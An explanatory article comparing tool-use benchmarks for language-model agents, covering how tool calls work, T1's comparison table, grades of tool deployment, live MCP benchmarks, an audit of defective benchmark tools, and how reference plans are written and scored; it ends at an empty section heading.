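# Comparing Tool-Use Benchmarks for LLM Agents

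## What a tool-use benchmark contains, and the table that compares them

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well a language model gets things done with external software, such as a flight search, a calculator or a company's database. A language model set up to do this is called an agent. *EgoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from first-person visual input, describes the early agent benchmarks, from 2023 on, as mostly testing whether a model could understand a tool's documentation and fill in the right values. Later ones, by its account, placed the model in a working terminal or database, or gave it tasks long enough to need planning.

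A paper that introduces a benchmark usually has a comparison table near the front. The rows list earlier benchmarks, the columns list properties, and ticks show which benchmarks have which properties. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2026) has one with columns such as "trajectory structure" and "query difficulty". The most important table here is in *T1* (Chakraborty, Dashore and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a dataset of conversations with a travel assistant. To read such a table, one needs to know first what it means for a language model to call a tool, and then what a benchmark contains.

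### How a language model calls a tool

A language model only produces text, so it cannot look up a fare or reserve a room by itself. It can do these things through tools, which are functions outside the model that it can call. A separate program adds a description of each available tool to the model's input, next to the user's message. The description gives the tool's name, what it does, and the parameters it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and argument values in an agreed format. The program then runs the function and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there.

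The documentation of LangChain's *Amadeus Toolkit*, which connects language models to a travel-data service, includes a record of such a loop. The model must find the departure time of the cheapest flight from Dallas to Lincoln, Nebraska, that leaves before noon on 10 March 2024. It first calls a tool named closest_airport with "Dallas, Texas" as the location. The tool returns the airport code DFW, and the model then searches for flights from that airport. Each call is one step, and the second step here depends on the result of the first.

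Some agents instead write their calls as code, so that a single output can contain several calls, with the result of one passed straight to the next. T1's agent, for example, writes Python that runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.

The descriptions of several hundred tools may not fit into the model's input, in which case the agent has to find the right tool before it can call it. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) provides a search tool for this. The model reduces the user's request to a few keywords, and the search tool returns the description of the tool that best matches them.

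The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard interface that agents use to find and call tools that run on servers. The benchmark MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks over 220 tools on 36 real MCP servers, according to *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026).

### The parts of a benchmark

An unusually exact description of a single benchmark item comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *GTA*, a benchmark of 229 tasks built around images. An item there has five parts, (F, Q, T, C, A). F is one or two image files, Q is the user's request, T is the set of tools that the task involves, and A is the final answer. C is the chain of steps that leads to the answer:

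C = {s₁, …, sₘ}, with sᵢ = (tᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the tool used at step i, aᵢ its arguments, and rᵢ the value it returned. We call C a reference plan, meaning the sequence of tool calls that a benchmark stores as a correct solution. A plan needs only the tools and arguments, but Wang and colleagues could also store return values because their annotators ran every tool while writing the chains.

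A task often has more than one correct solution. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang et al., 2023) notes that more than forty models in its collection could handle a task as simple as classifying an image. If a benchmark stores one of them as the reference, it needs a rule for scoring an agent that picks another.

The five letters leave out two things that belong to the benchmark as a whole. One is the environment, meaning whatever the tools read from or write to. *Thomas the Travel Agent*, a programming exercise from Northeastern University, has a small one. Students give an agent two tools for working with an invented set of flights. The first searches for flights between two cities on a given date, and the second takes a flight's ID and books it if seats remain. A comment in the sample code of an earlier version notes that the tools update the flight database. Only a booking changes it, by removing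 a seat. The end state is what the environment contains after the agent has finished, and it is a natural thing to inspect for tasks that involve bookings or cancellations.

An environment must also stay the same between runs, or two runs of the same agent will not be comparable. Li and colleagues reset their databases to default values before each evaluation. For tools that use outside sources, such as search engines, they recorded the results at one point in time and wrote them into the tool. Wang and colleagues kept a live web search but allowed only questions whose answers will not change. An annotator may ask for Tsinghua University's place in the 2024 QS ranking, but not for its place in the QS ranking with no year given.

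The other missing part is the evaluator, the program or judging model that decides whether a run passes. Patil and colleagues compare the model's call with calls in their dataset and do not need to run it. Li and colleagues check whether the agent's call makes the same database queries or changes as the annotated call and returns the same results. This is an execution check, which uses what happened when the calls ran, not only how the model wrote them. A third option is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the run and grades it. *MM-ToolSandBox* combines LLM judges that use written criteria with checks on the state of the environment.

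When a task is a conversation, the benchmark has to supply the user's side. T1 uses dialogues written in advance. *T1-Bench* (2026) instead uses a user simulator, a language model that plays a customer with a set goal and replies to whatever the agent says.

The last part of a benchmark is the score, which in the simplest case is the share of tasks the agent passes. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) reported that people answered 92% of its questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Such a percentage depends on every choice made before it, as one small task can show.

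### One task, from request to score

The T1 paper illustrates its dataset with a trip to San Jose. In a slightly simplified form, the task runs as follows.

A traveller wants a flight from New York to San Jose and a hotel there for three nights. The agent cannot search for either yet. The flight search requires a departure date, and the hotel search requires a check-in and a check-out date, so the agent asks for the missing dates. The traveller replies that both the flight and the hotel stay should start on 9 May. Now the agent has what it needs, and the reference plan is:

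```
search_flights(from: New York, to: San Jose, date: 9 May)
adjust_date(date: 9 May, add: 3 days)  ->  12 May
search_hotels(city: San Jose, check-in: 9 May, check-out: 12 May)
```

The traveller never mentions 12 May. The agent has to derive it from the check-in date and the length of the stay, which is the reason for the middle call. (The argument names above are simplified. T1's own agent also saves the search results for later use, and T1 treats the question about dates as a call to a tool named seek_information. Neither matters for the example.)

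A turn is one user message and the agent's response to it. The conversation therefore has two turns, and all three steps of the plan fall in the second. Turn counts in the literature are not always comparable because definitions differ. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, count each user or assistant message as a separate turn.

The task also crosses two domains, flights and hotels. A domain is a subject area with its own tools and data. Only the traveller's itinerary connects these two.

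The tools are the three functions in the plan, out of the fourteen that T1 offers. The environment is T1's largely invented flight and hotel data. None of the fourteen tools books anything, so an evaluator that checked the flight and hotel databases after the run would find them unchanged. The run changes only the agent's store of saved results.

Suppose an agent skips `adjust_date`, adds three days to 9 May itself, enters 12 May in the hotel search, and finds the same flights and hotels. Has it passed?

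An evaluator that demands the reference plan call for call will fail it. T1's measure for tool calls is more forgiving. It counts how often the agent's code calls each tool and compares the counts with those in the reference code. Both calls that the agent made belong in the plan, so precision is 2/2 = 1. The plan has three calls and the agent made two of them, so recall is 2/3. The usual way to combine the two numbers is F1, their harmonic mean:

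F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

An evaluator that compares only the flights and hotels found gives the run full marks. (T1 also reports a measure closer to this, based on the saved results.) The same run can therefore score 0, 0.8 or 1 depending on the evaluator, even though the traveller would notice no difference.

The order of the calls is a similar problem. adjust_date has to come before search_hotels, which uses its result, but search_flights could just as well come last. An evaluator that requires the printed order would penalise an agent for a choice that makes no difference.

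### The table in the T1 paper

T1's comparison table has nine rows. API-Bank has 314 hand-annotated conversations in which an agent uses 73 tools. APIBench, the dataset that came with Gorilla, tests whether a model can write the correct call to load one of 1,645 machine-learning models. GAIA has 466 questions that are simple for people but require reasoning, web browsing and tools. GTA provides 14 tools for multi-step tasks involving images. *m&m's* (2024) also has multi-step tasks, which mix text with other media, and people verified its plans.

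ToolBench contains tasks that ChatGPT wrote for more than 16,000 web services. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists a different ToolBench, by Xu and colleagues, with 795 instructions. T1 refers to the larger one, by Qin and colleagues, as its reference list shows. Toolformer is a language model that learned to call tools, and its paper presents a training method rather than a benchmark. In TravelPlanner, an agent plans a multi-day itinerary within a budget and other constraints. T1 itself has 13,500 conversations about flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions.

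These are the marks in the version of May 2025:

| Dataset | Deployed tools | Human annotated tool planning | Execution result evaluation | Multi-turn context planning | Multi-domain tool planning |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| API-Bank | ✓ (probably) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| APIBench | | | ✓ | | |
| GAIA | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| GTA | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| m&m's | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| ToolBench | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
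| Toolformer | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| TravelPlanner | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| T1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The marks above come from text that software extracted from the PDF, and such software garbles symbols. API-Bank's first mark comes out as a slash, but it is very likely a tick, because the extracted text of API-Bank's own comparison table also has a slash in API-Bank's row, under an ability that the caption says the benchmark covers. The blank cells are a little less certain, since a faint cross could have been lost in extraction, though a cross and a blank would presumably mean the same thing. The printed table is a safer source for any argument that depends on a single cell. Chakraborty and colleagues revised the paper for the NeurIPS conference later in 2025, extending its evaluation to proprietary models.

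On this reading, the table has 29 ticks in 45 cells. All nine benchmarks have a tick for execution result evaluation, so that column doesn't distinguish between them. Four have a tick for multi-turn context planning and two for multi-domain tool planning. Only T1 has a tick in every column. API-Bank, GTA, m&m's and TravelPlanner each miss one tick, in one of those two planning columns. The same two columns match T1's aim of offering a "multi-domain, multi-turn" dataset. Including them is reasonable, since people build a benchmark to supply something they think the others lack. Still, the choice of columns and rows settles much of the result in advance. Tau-Bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with users as well as tools, appears in the T1 paper's survey of related work but has no row in the table.

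The T1 paper names the five columns of its table but doesn't define them. Three of the names have close counterparts in the GTA paper's table from the year before ("real deployed tools", "human annotated tool chains" and "execution result evaluation"), and all six of that table's rows recur in T1's, so the later table probably grew out of the earlier one. The GTA paper explains that its own tools are "executable rather than simulated by text description". A reader could apply that explanation to T1's first column, but the T1 paper doesn't say that it used the same test for Toolformer or TravelPlanner.

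The table does not define its columns, and their names are not clear enough to apply without definitions. APIBench, for example, has only one tick, for execution result evaluation. Yet Patil and colleagues score the written form of a call, and they say their system for running the calls "is not a focus of this paper". Either the tick is a mistake or the column means something other than its name suggests, and readers cannot tell which from the table alone.

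To interpret a table like this one, readers need a definition of each tick that is precise enough for two people classifying the same benchmark to agree. They also need to know what a full row implies about how well a benchmark measures agents.

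## When a tool counts as deployed

The first column of T1's comparison table is headed "Deployed tools". The closest thing to a definition is the GTA paper's remark about its own tools, and by that definition a tool is deployed if something executes when the agent calls it. A few lines of Python that search a list of invented flights would therefore get the same tick as an airline's own booking system. But an agent tested on the Python never has to deal with an expired password, a server that takes too long to answer or a fare that has gone up since yesterday, so a good score there is weak evidence that it could handle them.

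A scale of deployment is more useful than a yes-or-no label. A benchmark's position on the scale depends on what produces the values returned by the agent's tool calls during the scored run.

| Grade | What produces the value that comes back |
|---|---|
| Described | Nothing: the agent writes a call and no tool runs |
| Imitated | A language model that makes up a plausible result |
| Coded | A program that works on data the benchmark's authors invented or froze |
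| Hosted | A program that the authors run themselves and that does the real job, such as reading the text in a photograph |
| Live service | A service that somebody else runs, which the agent reaches over the internet |
| Live MCP server | A working server that also has users outside the benchmark, which the agent reaches through MCP |

If a deployed tool is one that actually runs when called, the line falls between "imitated" and "coded".

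TaskBench's tools exist only as descriptions. According to *m&m's*, it gives the model a list of tools without any code for them, and its requests mention files such as "example.png" that do not exist. In ToolEmu, a language model emulates the tools' execution. *m&m's* presents a rival benchmark, so its account of both may stress the difference, though the missing files are easy to check. Its complaint still seems sound. An agent that never sees a result cannot correct itself after an error, so TaskBench cannot show whether error messages help. An emulated tool returns a result for any call, including one too dangerous to run, but that result may differ from what the real tool would have returned.

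Using MCP tools does not by itself earn a benchmark the top grade, because MCP is an interface and any code can run behind it. *MCPAgentBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) collected the definitions of more than 20,000 MCP tools and rebuilt 141 of them as local servers with one tool each. The names and parameters are authentic, but the code behind them is mock code that a language model wrote and experts corrected. Liu and colleagues chose this design because remote servers make results hard to reproduce, but it puts their benchmark at "coded", along with T1.

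### The rows of T1's table on the scale

| Row | Mark in T1's table | Grade |
|---|:---:|---|
| API-Bank | ✓ (probably) | Coded, with recorded results for outside sources |
| APIBench | | Described |
| GAIA | | None, since the agent brings its own tools |
| GTA | ✓ | Hosted, with a live web search |
| m&m's | ✓ | Hosted, with nine live services |
| ToolBench | ✓ | Live service |
| Toolformer | ✓ | Probably hosted |
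| TravelPlanner | ✓ | Coded |
| T1 | ✓ | Coded |

Tools run in all seven ticked rows and in neither of the two blank ones, so the column is consistent, at least if "deployed" means only "runs when called". But the column is coarse, since the seven ticks cover three grades and some mixtures of them.

Benchmarks that mix kinds of tools are common enough that a single grade per benchmark can mislead. Of the 33 tools in *m&m's*, 13 are machine-learning models, 11 are image-processing modules and nine are free public services. Unlike the image modules, the public services can change or disappear without any change to the benchmark. Toolformer is harder to grade. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists five tools for it, which do arithmetic, give the date, translate, search and answer questions. All five can run on a laboratory's own machines, so "hosted" is the most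 likely grade.

APIBench shows why the scale has to go by what happens in the scored run. Its tools are real machine-learning models that anyone can download and run. As *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) describes, Patil and colleagues took them from three public collections, including 925 from Hugging Face alone. But the evaluation checks only the text of the call, so having working tools adds nothing to what the score measures. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ToolBench, counts the real calls behind several datasets and reports 568 for API-Bank and zero for APIBench.

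GAIA doesn't fit on the scale because whoever tests an agent on its questions must supply the browser, calculator or other tools the agent needs. T1's blank for GAIA is right in that GAIA itself deploys no tools. But APIBench gets the same blank because its tools exist and go unused, whereas an agent working on GAIA may use live services throughout. A GAIA score therefore depends on both the model and the tools it was given, and two teams could run the same model with different browsers and get different results without either making a mistake.

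Of the ticks for deployed tools, the one T1 gives itself is the most open to dispute, because its flight search runs over 480,410 synthetic flights. The tick would be wrong if "deployed" meant "in service somewhere", but it holds on the weaker meaning that the tool works when called, since the search does run and a price filter does remove the expensive flights. Chakraborty and colleagues invented the airlines and hotels partly so that a model could not answer from memory. A model may remember facts about a famous hotel from its training and answer correctly without a search.

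TravelPlanner belongs in the same category as T1. Its tools run real searches, but on a fixed database whose prices never change. A stricter definition of "deployed" that excluded T1 would also have to exclude TravelPlanner, and very likely API-Bank.

### What happened to ToolBench

Benchmark developers can keep anything they control unchanged from one test to the next. A live service is more realistic because they don't control it, but that lack of control can also cause problems, as ToolBench shows.

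Qin and colleagues took ToolBench's tools from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer access to services such as weather, sport and finance. Each tool has one or more APIs (application programming interfaces), the parts of a service that other programs can call. The team started with 53,190 APIs and removed those that returned errors or worked badly, which left 16,464. Because a service's responses may change over time and most requests have many possible solutions, they judged it infeasible to write a fixed reference plan for each test task and had ChatGPT grade the runs instead.

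*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) repeated four of the published experiments within months of ToolBench's release, using the same settings, and every method did worse than it had in the original paper. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote calls to the original APIs, and only 44.4% of them succeeded.

Some of the failed calls lacked authorisation, and others failed because ToolBench had made errors in processing the documentation, which Guo and colleagues could repair. The figure therefore doesn't show that more than half the services had shut down. An agent under test gets an error whatever the cause, but the failures caused by ToolBench's own files would have occurred even if every service had been stable.

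To measure how much failing tools affect scores, Guo and colleagues disabled 10%, then 20%, then 50% of the working tools. Scores fell considerably as the share grew. A ToolBench result therefore depends on which tools are working on the day of the test, and comparing a model tested in 2023 with one tested in 2024 partly compares the state of RapidAPI in those years.

Their remedy is a server that stands between the agent and the services. When a call arrives, the server works through three sources in order:

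1. It looks for the same call, with the same arguments, in a store of 164,980 earlier responses.
2. If the store has no match, it tries the real service.
3. If the service fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates it, using the documentation and up to five real calls as examples.

The store keeps every response, which makes the next run repeatable. But a response that GPT-4 Turbo invented will look like any other stored response, and every later agent that makes the same call will receive it. In terms of the scale, a single task may now mix recorded, live and imitated responses, and the mixture an agent gets depends on how common its calls are. An agent that makes a call nobody has tried before is the most likely to receive an invented response.

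ToolBench's scores could vary even when its tools did not, because its evaluator used a model in each run to decide whether a task was solvable, and passed the agent by default if the task was judged unsolvable. On the same 200 tasks, it found 168 solvable in one run and 116 in another. Guo and colleagues therefore fixed the set of solvable tasks in advance, keeping 765 of 1,100, and used a stronger model as judge.

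*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) imitates APIs with a model that the researchers trained for the purpose on 110,700 samples of API use from StableToolBench's records, instead of a general model given a few examples. This should make the imitation more faithful where the records are rich. The APIs are still imitated, though, and marking them as deployed tools in a comparison table would hide that.

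### Live servers and answers that change

Despite this history, several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 used live tools again, this time through MCP. They differ in how they score tasks whose correct answers may change from one day to the next.

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connected agents to 28 live servers with 250 tools and gave them 104 tasks. One server searches medical literature and clinical trials. Another, Math MCP, calculates sums and averages, which requires no connection to the outside world. A third performs I Ching divination by tossing three coins, so its results would differ between calls even if nothing in the outside world changed.

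MCP-Bench handles changing answers by not storing any. Fixed rules check whether the agent called tools that exist, with well-formed arguments, and whether the calls ran. An LLM judge then grades the run using the task, the agent's final answer and a summary of what the tools returned. The judge is also given a more explicit version of the task and an analysis of which tools depend on which, both hidden from the agent. If a trial has closed since yesterday, the judge uses today's result instead of an outdated stored answer.

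This gives up a fixed point of comparison. The judge can notice when an answer disagrees with what the tools returned, but if a server returned something false or incomplete, so is the judge's evidence. Two agents tested a month apart may also have had tasks of different difficulty. Availability seems to have been good during the test. The best model's calls ran without error 99.1% of the time, which could not have happened if many servers had been down. This doesn't show that the servers will stay available, since ToolBench's services also worked when Qin and colleagues selected them.

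*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) generates a new reference output each time an agent is tested. Each of its 101 tasks has a reference plan that was checked over several trials. Writing and checking the plans took about 120 hours of work by people with doctoral training. At test time, two agents start in parallel on the live servers. One follows the plan step by step, while the agent under test gets only the request. An LLM judge compares their outputs. Both agents see current data, so a changed price changes the reference as well. However, the agent that follows the plan is itself a language model, GPT-4.1. If it makes a mistake, or if a server fails only during its run, the comparison will be wrong through no fault of the agent under test.

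*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement of how fast live tools change. The researchers re-ran 246 recorded solutions against the live servers and compared the results of each call with the original ones. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned exactly the same result as before. Nearly all the others also succeeded but returned something different. Only 0.4% showed a definite break, such as a tool whose parameters had changed. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. Even if all of those failures were permanent, at most 26% of all calls would have broken.

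This result, compared with ToolBench's, suggests that the problem has changed. In early 2024, calls to old tools often failed with errors that an experimenter could see. In the newer measurement, calls usually work but return different answers, so a stored answer goes out of date without warning. The comparison is loose because the two measurements used different tools and methods. In the newer one, results varied widely by subject. Tools for software developers reproduced 90% of their results, while searches of scholarly and government sources reproduced between 19% and 25%. An evaluation on live data would therefore be unstable in some subjects and nearly stable in others.

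Kamiński and colleagues respond by building tasks on live servers and scoring agents on recordings. An agent pursues a goal on the real servers. If it succeeds, a language model lists the effects that any solution must produce, such as fetching a year of share prices, and the tools that could produce each. The agents under test then work in a replay of that run. A call that is close enough to a recorded one returns the recorded result, and any other call returns an error. The best of 24 models succeeded in all three attempts on 51% of the 750 tasks, which were built from 121 servers.

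The phrase "over Live MCP Servers" in the paper's subtitle describes how the tasks were created, but the scored runs use recordings instead of live servers. An agent therefore fails if it finds a good route that the original run never took, a limitation the authors openly accept for the sake of a fair comparison. Their software also has a live mode that allows new routes, but they exclude it from the ranking because a result would depend on its date. A table entry for a benchmark like this one should include both "built on live servers" and "scored on recordings".

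Whatever the scoring method, realism is also limited by the need to avoid real side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files several thousand times. About 12% of the tasks in DynamicMCPBench's full collection change something on a server, and DynamicMCPBench requires every such server to run in a sandbox. Agents can read live data, but they nearly always write to a copy, so the copy's reliability matters. *T1-Bench*, whose tasks include bookings and cancellations, uses fixed data and executable tools to keep results reproducible, which was still a reasonable choice in 2026.

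### Tools that run but do not do their job

So far the scale has relied on the assumption that a tool that runs works as described. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested that assumption on 34 tools that are supposed to change an environment's state. The tools come from four benchmarks: MedAgentBench, which uses simulated patient records; tau2-bench, a successor to Tau-Bench that covers customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company; AgentDojo, which tests agents' resistance to malicious instructions hidden in data; and MM-ToolSandBox.

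Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a tool's description as a contract. Someone reads everything the agent can see about the tool, including its documentation and the messages it returns, and turns each promise into a condition that a program can check. For a tool that adds data to a phone plan, one condition is that the line must be active. Where the set-up allows it, a checker then starts a fresh environment, saves its state, calls the tool, saves the state again and compares the two states. The researchers define six classes of failure, and they confirmed seven defects in the 34 tools.

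| Class | What goes wrong | A case from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success but the promised change is missing | MedAgentBench: a write to a patient's record changes nothing |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts although a stated condition does not hold | tau2-bench: a suspended phone line receives 40 GB of data and a bill for $80 |
| Ignored argument | A value that should matter makes no difference | AgentDojo: a car rental loses its end time |
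| Partial effect | Some promised changes happen and others do not | tau2-bench: a cancelled flight booking never frees its seats |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls lead to a state that should be impossible | None found |
| Reset leak | Traces of one run survive into the next | None found |

MedAgentBench is the clearest case. To add an order to a patient's record, an agent sends the details in a POST request, the standard web command for sending data to a server. The benchmark's program checks that the request is in a readable format and returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully". However, no code in the benchmark then adds the order, so the record doesn't change.

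The grader does not detect this because it does not check the record either. It searches the transcript for the success message and compares the contents of the agent's request with what was expected. Half of the benchmark's 300 tasks involve a write, and the grader does not read the written record back in any of them. The published success rates for these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across twelve models, therefore measure how often an agent sent the right request.

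The MedAgentBench paper explains that the benchmark checks only the contents of write requests, without carrying them out. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but the agent has no access to the paper. A hospital would want an agent to confirm its orders by opening the patient's record. Read requests do work in this environment, so an agent that did this would find no order there. It might then send the order again or report a failure, and either could count against it.

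Every simulated environment needs simplifications, and Bellibatlu and colleagues consider one "benign exactly when it is advertised", meaning that it is disclosed in text the agent can read. The programmers' intentions do not matter. The programmers of tau2-bench knew about the seats that stay occupied and recorded the gap in a log line, but the agent never sees the log. The maintainers of MedAgentBench could satisfy the rule either by making the write work or by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions.

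Under the rule, T1's synthetic flights are not a defect, because the tool is presented as searching a set of flights and does so. Disclosing that a tool is simulated would make a benchmark fair to careful agents, but the benchmark still wouldn't test whether agents are careful, since an agent that knows its orders have no effect has no reason to check them. The rule determines only whether the agent was misled, so the grade of the tool still matters for judging how much the task resembles real work.

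Whether such defects change tau2-bench scores depends on what the agent does. In 1,120 of the benchmark's telephone tasks, the reference plan adds data to a line that is always active, so the missing check has no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues altered each plan to suspend the line first and reactivate it afterwards, and the evaluator gave all 1,120 altered plans full marks. After they repaired the tool so that it rejected suspended lines, the evaluator failed all 1,120. The defect can thus turn a fail into a pass, but nobody knows how often a real agent adds data to a suspended line, and the audit does not connect any defect to a particular published score.

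The audit also found seven defects in 34 tools, but this does not estimate how common defects are, because two of the four benchmarks were chosen for defects the researchers already knew about. People found most of the defects by reading the code, and the checker mainly confirmed them afterwards. The study gives a defect rate only for AgentDojo, where the researchers went on to cover all 25 tools that change state. At least five of these tools do not match their descriptions. One of these mismatches was previously unknown, in a calendar tool that leaves cancelled events in the calendar, contrary to its documentation.

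"At least" is necessary because the checker misses many defects. The researchers planted 51 defects in real tools. The checker caught 11 and missed 33, and the remaining seven runs gave no usable result. In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract included a condition that covered the defect, but none of the test calls exposed it. False alarms were rarer. All 25 of the checker's flags on planted defects, in real tools and in a small practice environment, were correct, although it also flagged two of five harmless cases designed to look suspicious. A flag is therefore worth taking seriously, but a tool that passes may still have a defect that no test call triggered.

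## Who wrote the reference plan

Seven of the nine datasets in T1's table have a tick for "human annotated tool planning". The heading doesn't specify what people did by hand, and there are at least five possibilities.

| What people did | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the request | A person thought of the task | GTA |
| Wrote the plan | A person worked out a solution | GTA, T1 |
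| Ran the plan | The solution works with the tools as they are | GTA |
| Approved a generated plan | A person read the solution and found it right | m&m's |
| Wrote only the final answer | A person knows the right result, whatever the route to it | GAIA |

A benchmark can fit several of these rows at once, unless it fits the last. Only the three middle rows concern a plan. T1 is in the second row because programmers wrote its plans as code, for dialogues that a language model had drafted. GAIA fits the last row in terms of scoring, which depends only on the final answer.

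### Two constructions behind one tick

GTA and m&m's get the same mark, though their makers worked in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues began GTA with the requests. Experts first wrote sample questions, each with its images, tools, steps and answer. In one, the agent must work out the cost of the beer on a table from a photograph of the bottles and another of the menu. Annotators then changed the scene but kept roughly the same tools, turning the beer question into one about how many boxes of eggs a cook needs for twelve servings. Requests could not reveal which tool to use, so "Please describe the image for me" was not allowed, because one of GTA's fourteen tools describes images.

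Three annotators who had studied computer science then solved each request by calling the deployed tools by hand and recording each step. If a tool failed, for example because the text-recognition tool misread a diagram, they discarded the request. This left 229 requests and 557 recorded calls, about 2.4 per request.

Discarding those requests keeps the reference plans sound, but it also removes many of the cases where a tool returns something false and a careful agent would notice. In this respect, GTA is easier than everyday work with the same tools.

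The developers of *m&m's* began with the plans:

1. They drew a graph of 33 tools, with an arrow wherever the output of one tool fits the input of another. Image classification has an arrow to Wikipedia search, for instance, because it returns a label that one can look up. A path through the graph gives the tool sequence of a plan.
2. They attached a real input to each sequence, such as a photograph from an existing dataset.
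3. GPT-4 received the tools and the input and wrote requests to fit them, without naming the tools.
4. A program filled in the arguments. GPT-4 then rewrote the prompts for generating text and images, turning "a shark", for example, into a description of a children's book cover.
5. Three computer science students looked at all 4,427 pairs of request and plan, and gave each a 1 if the plan would resolve the request perfectly and a 0 if not. All three gave a 1 to 1,565 of them.

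People wrote neither the requests nor the plans in m&m's, but three students reviewed what the machines produced, and almost two thirds of it failed to get approval from all three. The students often disagreed. Any two of them gave the same mark 76% of the time on average. If u is the share of items on which all three agreed, this average equals u + (1 − u)/3, because a two-to-one vote still contains one pair of people who agree, so u is about 64%. Since all three approved 35% of the items, they all rejected about 28% and split on the remaining 36% (assuming that the agreement figures cover all 4,427 items). Whether a plan answers a request is evidently a matter of opinion in many cases, and requiring unanimous approval kept only the plans that clearly did.

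The developers later dropped 349 of the approved plans, or 22%, because they produced poor results when run. In some of these, a question-answering tool in the middle of the sequence returned an empty answer. Wang and colleagues did not need this clean-up, because their annotators ran each plan while writing it. The developers removed another 334 plans so that image generation would not dominate, and used the remaining 882 for their evaluation.

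Whether the request or the plan was written first probably affects difficulty too. A request written to fit a plan tends to follow the plan's steps. Wang and colleagues quote a request from m&m's for an illustration, then the objects in it, then labels on them, in the same order as the plan. One of their own requests is to turn a table into a chart in the style of an example image. The agent has to work out that it must read the table, describe the example and then draw the plot.

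The GTA team presumably picked examples that favour GTA, but the scores support the same conclusion. GPT-4's F1 for choosing tools was 88% on m&m's and between 65% and 90% on GTA's four tool categories. This comparison is rough because the two teams tested different versions of GPT-4 on different tools.

A model may also have an advantage in solving tasks it wrote. GPT-4 wrote the requests in m&m's, and versions of GPT-4 got the two highest scores for choosing tools, but they may just have been the best models tested. Kamiński and colleagues checked for such an advantage in DynamicMCPBench, whose tasks come from several families of models. On average, models did only half a percentage point better on tasks from their own family. GLM-5.1 was a large exception, scoring 72% on its own family's tasks and 46% on the rest. This check isn't possible when one model wrote all the tasks.

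### Toolformer's tick

Toolformer also has a tick for human-annotated planning, and it is hard to see why. People wrote a handful of example calls for each tool. The model then inserted its own calls into ordinary text, and a program ran them. A filter kept a call only if its result made the following words easier for the model to predict. Finally, the model trained on the text containing the remaining calls, which no person had written or approved.

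The tick might refer to the handful of examples, but then almost any dataset that a model generated from a few human samples would qualify, and the column would hardly distinguish between datasets. It might instead refer to the tests of the finished model, which used existing sets of questions with known answers. Those answers belong in the last row of the table above and are unrelated to planning. Or the tick may be a mistake.

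ChatGPT produced ToolBench's tasks and solutions, and T1's table leaves ToolBench's cell blank. A rule that requires human involvement in the plans would leave the cells for both ToolBench and Toolformer blank. A rule that separates them would have to be something like "people supplied or approved something that the score depends on". That would also fit GTA, m&m's and GAIA, but readers who see the words "tool planning" will expect much more.

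### Scoring a run against the plan

In the San Jose trip, the agent that worked out the check-out date itself instead of calling adjust_date got an F1 of 0.8. Its precision was 1 because all its calls were in the plan, and its recall was 2/3 because it made two of the plan's three calls.

Now suppose that a second agent calls all three tools but adds two days to 9 May instead of three. It searches for a hotel until 11 May, so the traveller has no bed for the last night. These are the two agents' scores:

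| Measure | Skips adjust_date | Adds two days instead of three |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| F1 over tool names | 0.8 | 1 |
| F1 over tool names with argument names | 0.8 | 1 |
| F1 over argument values | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Right hotel dates? | Yes | No |

The reference plan contains eight argument values: three for the flight search, two for the date calculation and three for the hotel search. The first agent supplies six values, all correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 6/8. The second agent supplies eight values, of which six are correct. An evaluator that checks only argument names therefore ranks the second agent higher, despite its two wrong values. The first agent correctly ranks higher only if the evaluator also checks the values.

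The main scores in *m&m's* are based only on the names of tools and arguments. The paper reports results for argument values in an appendix, with a warning that a value can be right without matching the stored one, especially if it is free text such as an image prompt. GPT-4 produced the full reference sequence of tools in about 70% of tasks. When every argument value also had to match exactly, the figure fell to about 15%. Accepting text values that implied the reference text raised it to between 41% and 43%, so roughly half of the drop was due to differences in wording.

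Chakraborty and colleagues compare values in T1 after standardising them so that the order of items in a list doesn't matter. They leave out the calls that save and fetch earlier results, because an agent can give a saved result any name.

Evaluators also need a rule for repeated calls. The evaluator in m&m's compares sets of tool names, so an agent that should search for hotels in two cities but searches in only one still gets a perfect score. T1's evaluator counts the calls and would give this agent a recall of 1/2.

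If a plan uses the same tool more than once, the evaluator must also decide which of the agent's calls to compare with which reference calls. Suppose a plan contains one search for hotels in San Jose and another for hotels in San Jose with a pool, and the evaluator doesn't penalize extra arguments. An agent makes both searches, but does the pool search first. An evaluator that pairs calls in the order they arrive may match the pool search with the reference call that doesn't mention a pool. The agent's other search then can't match the remaining reference call, because it lacks the pool argument. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating agents, avoids this by looking for the pairing with the most matches overall.

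### Locating errors and penalising alternatives

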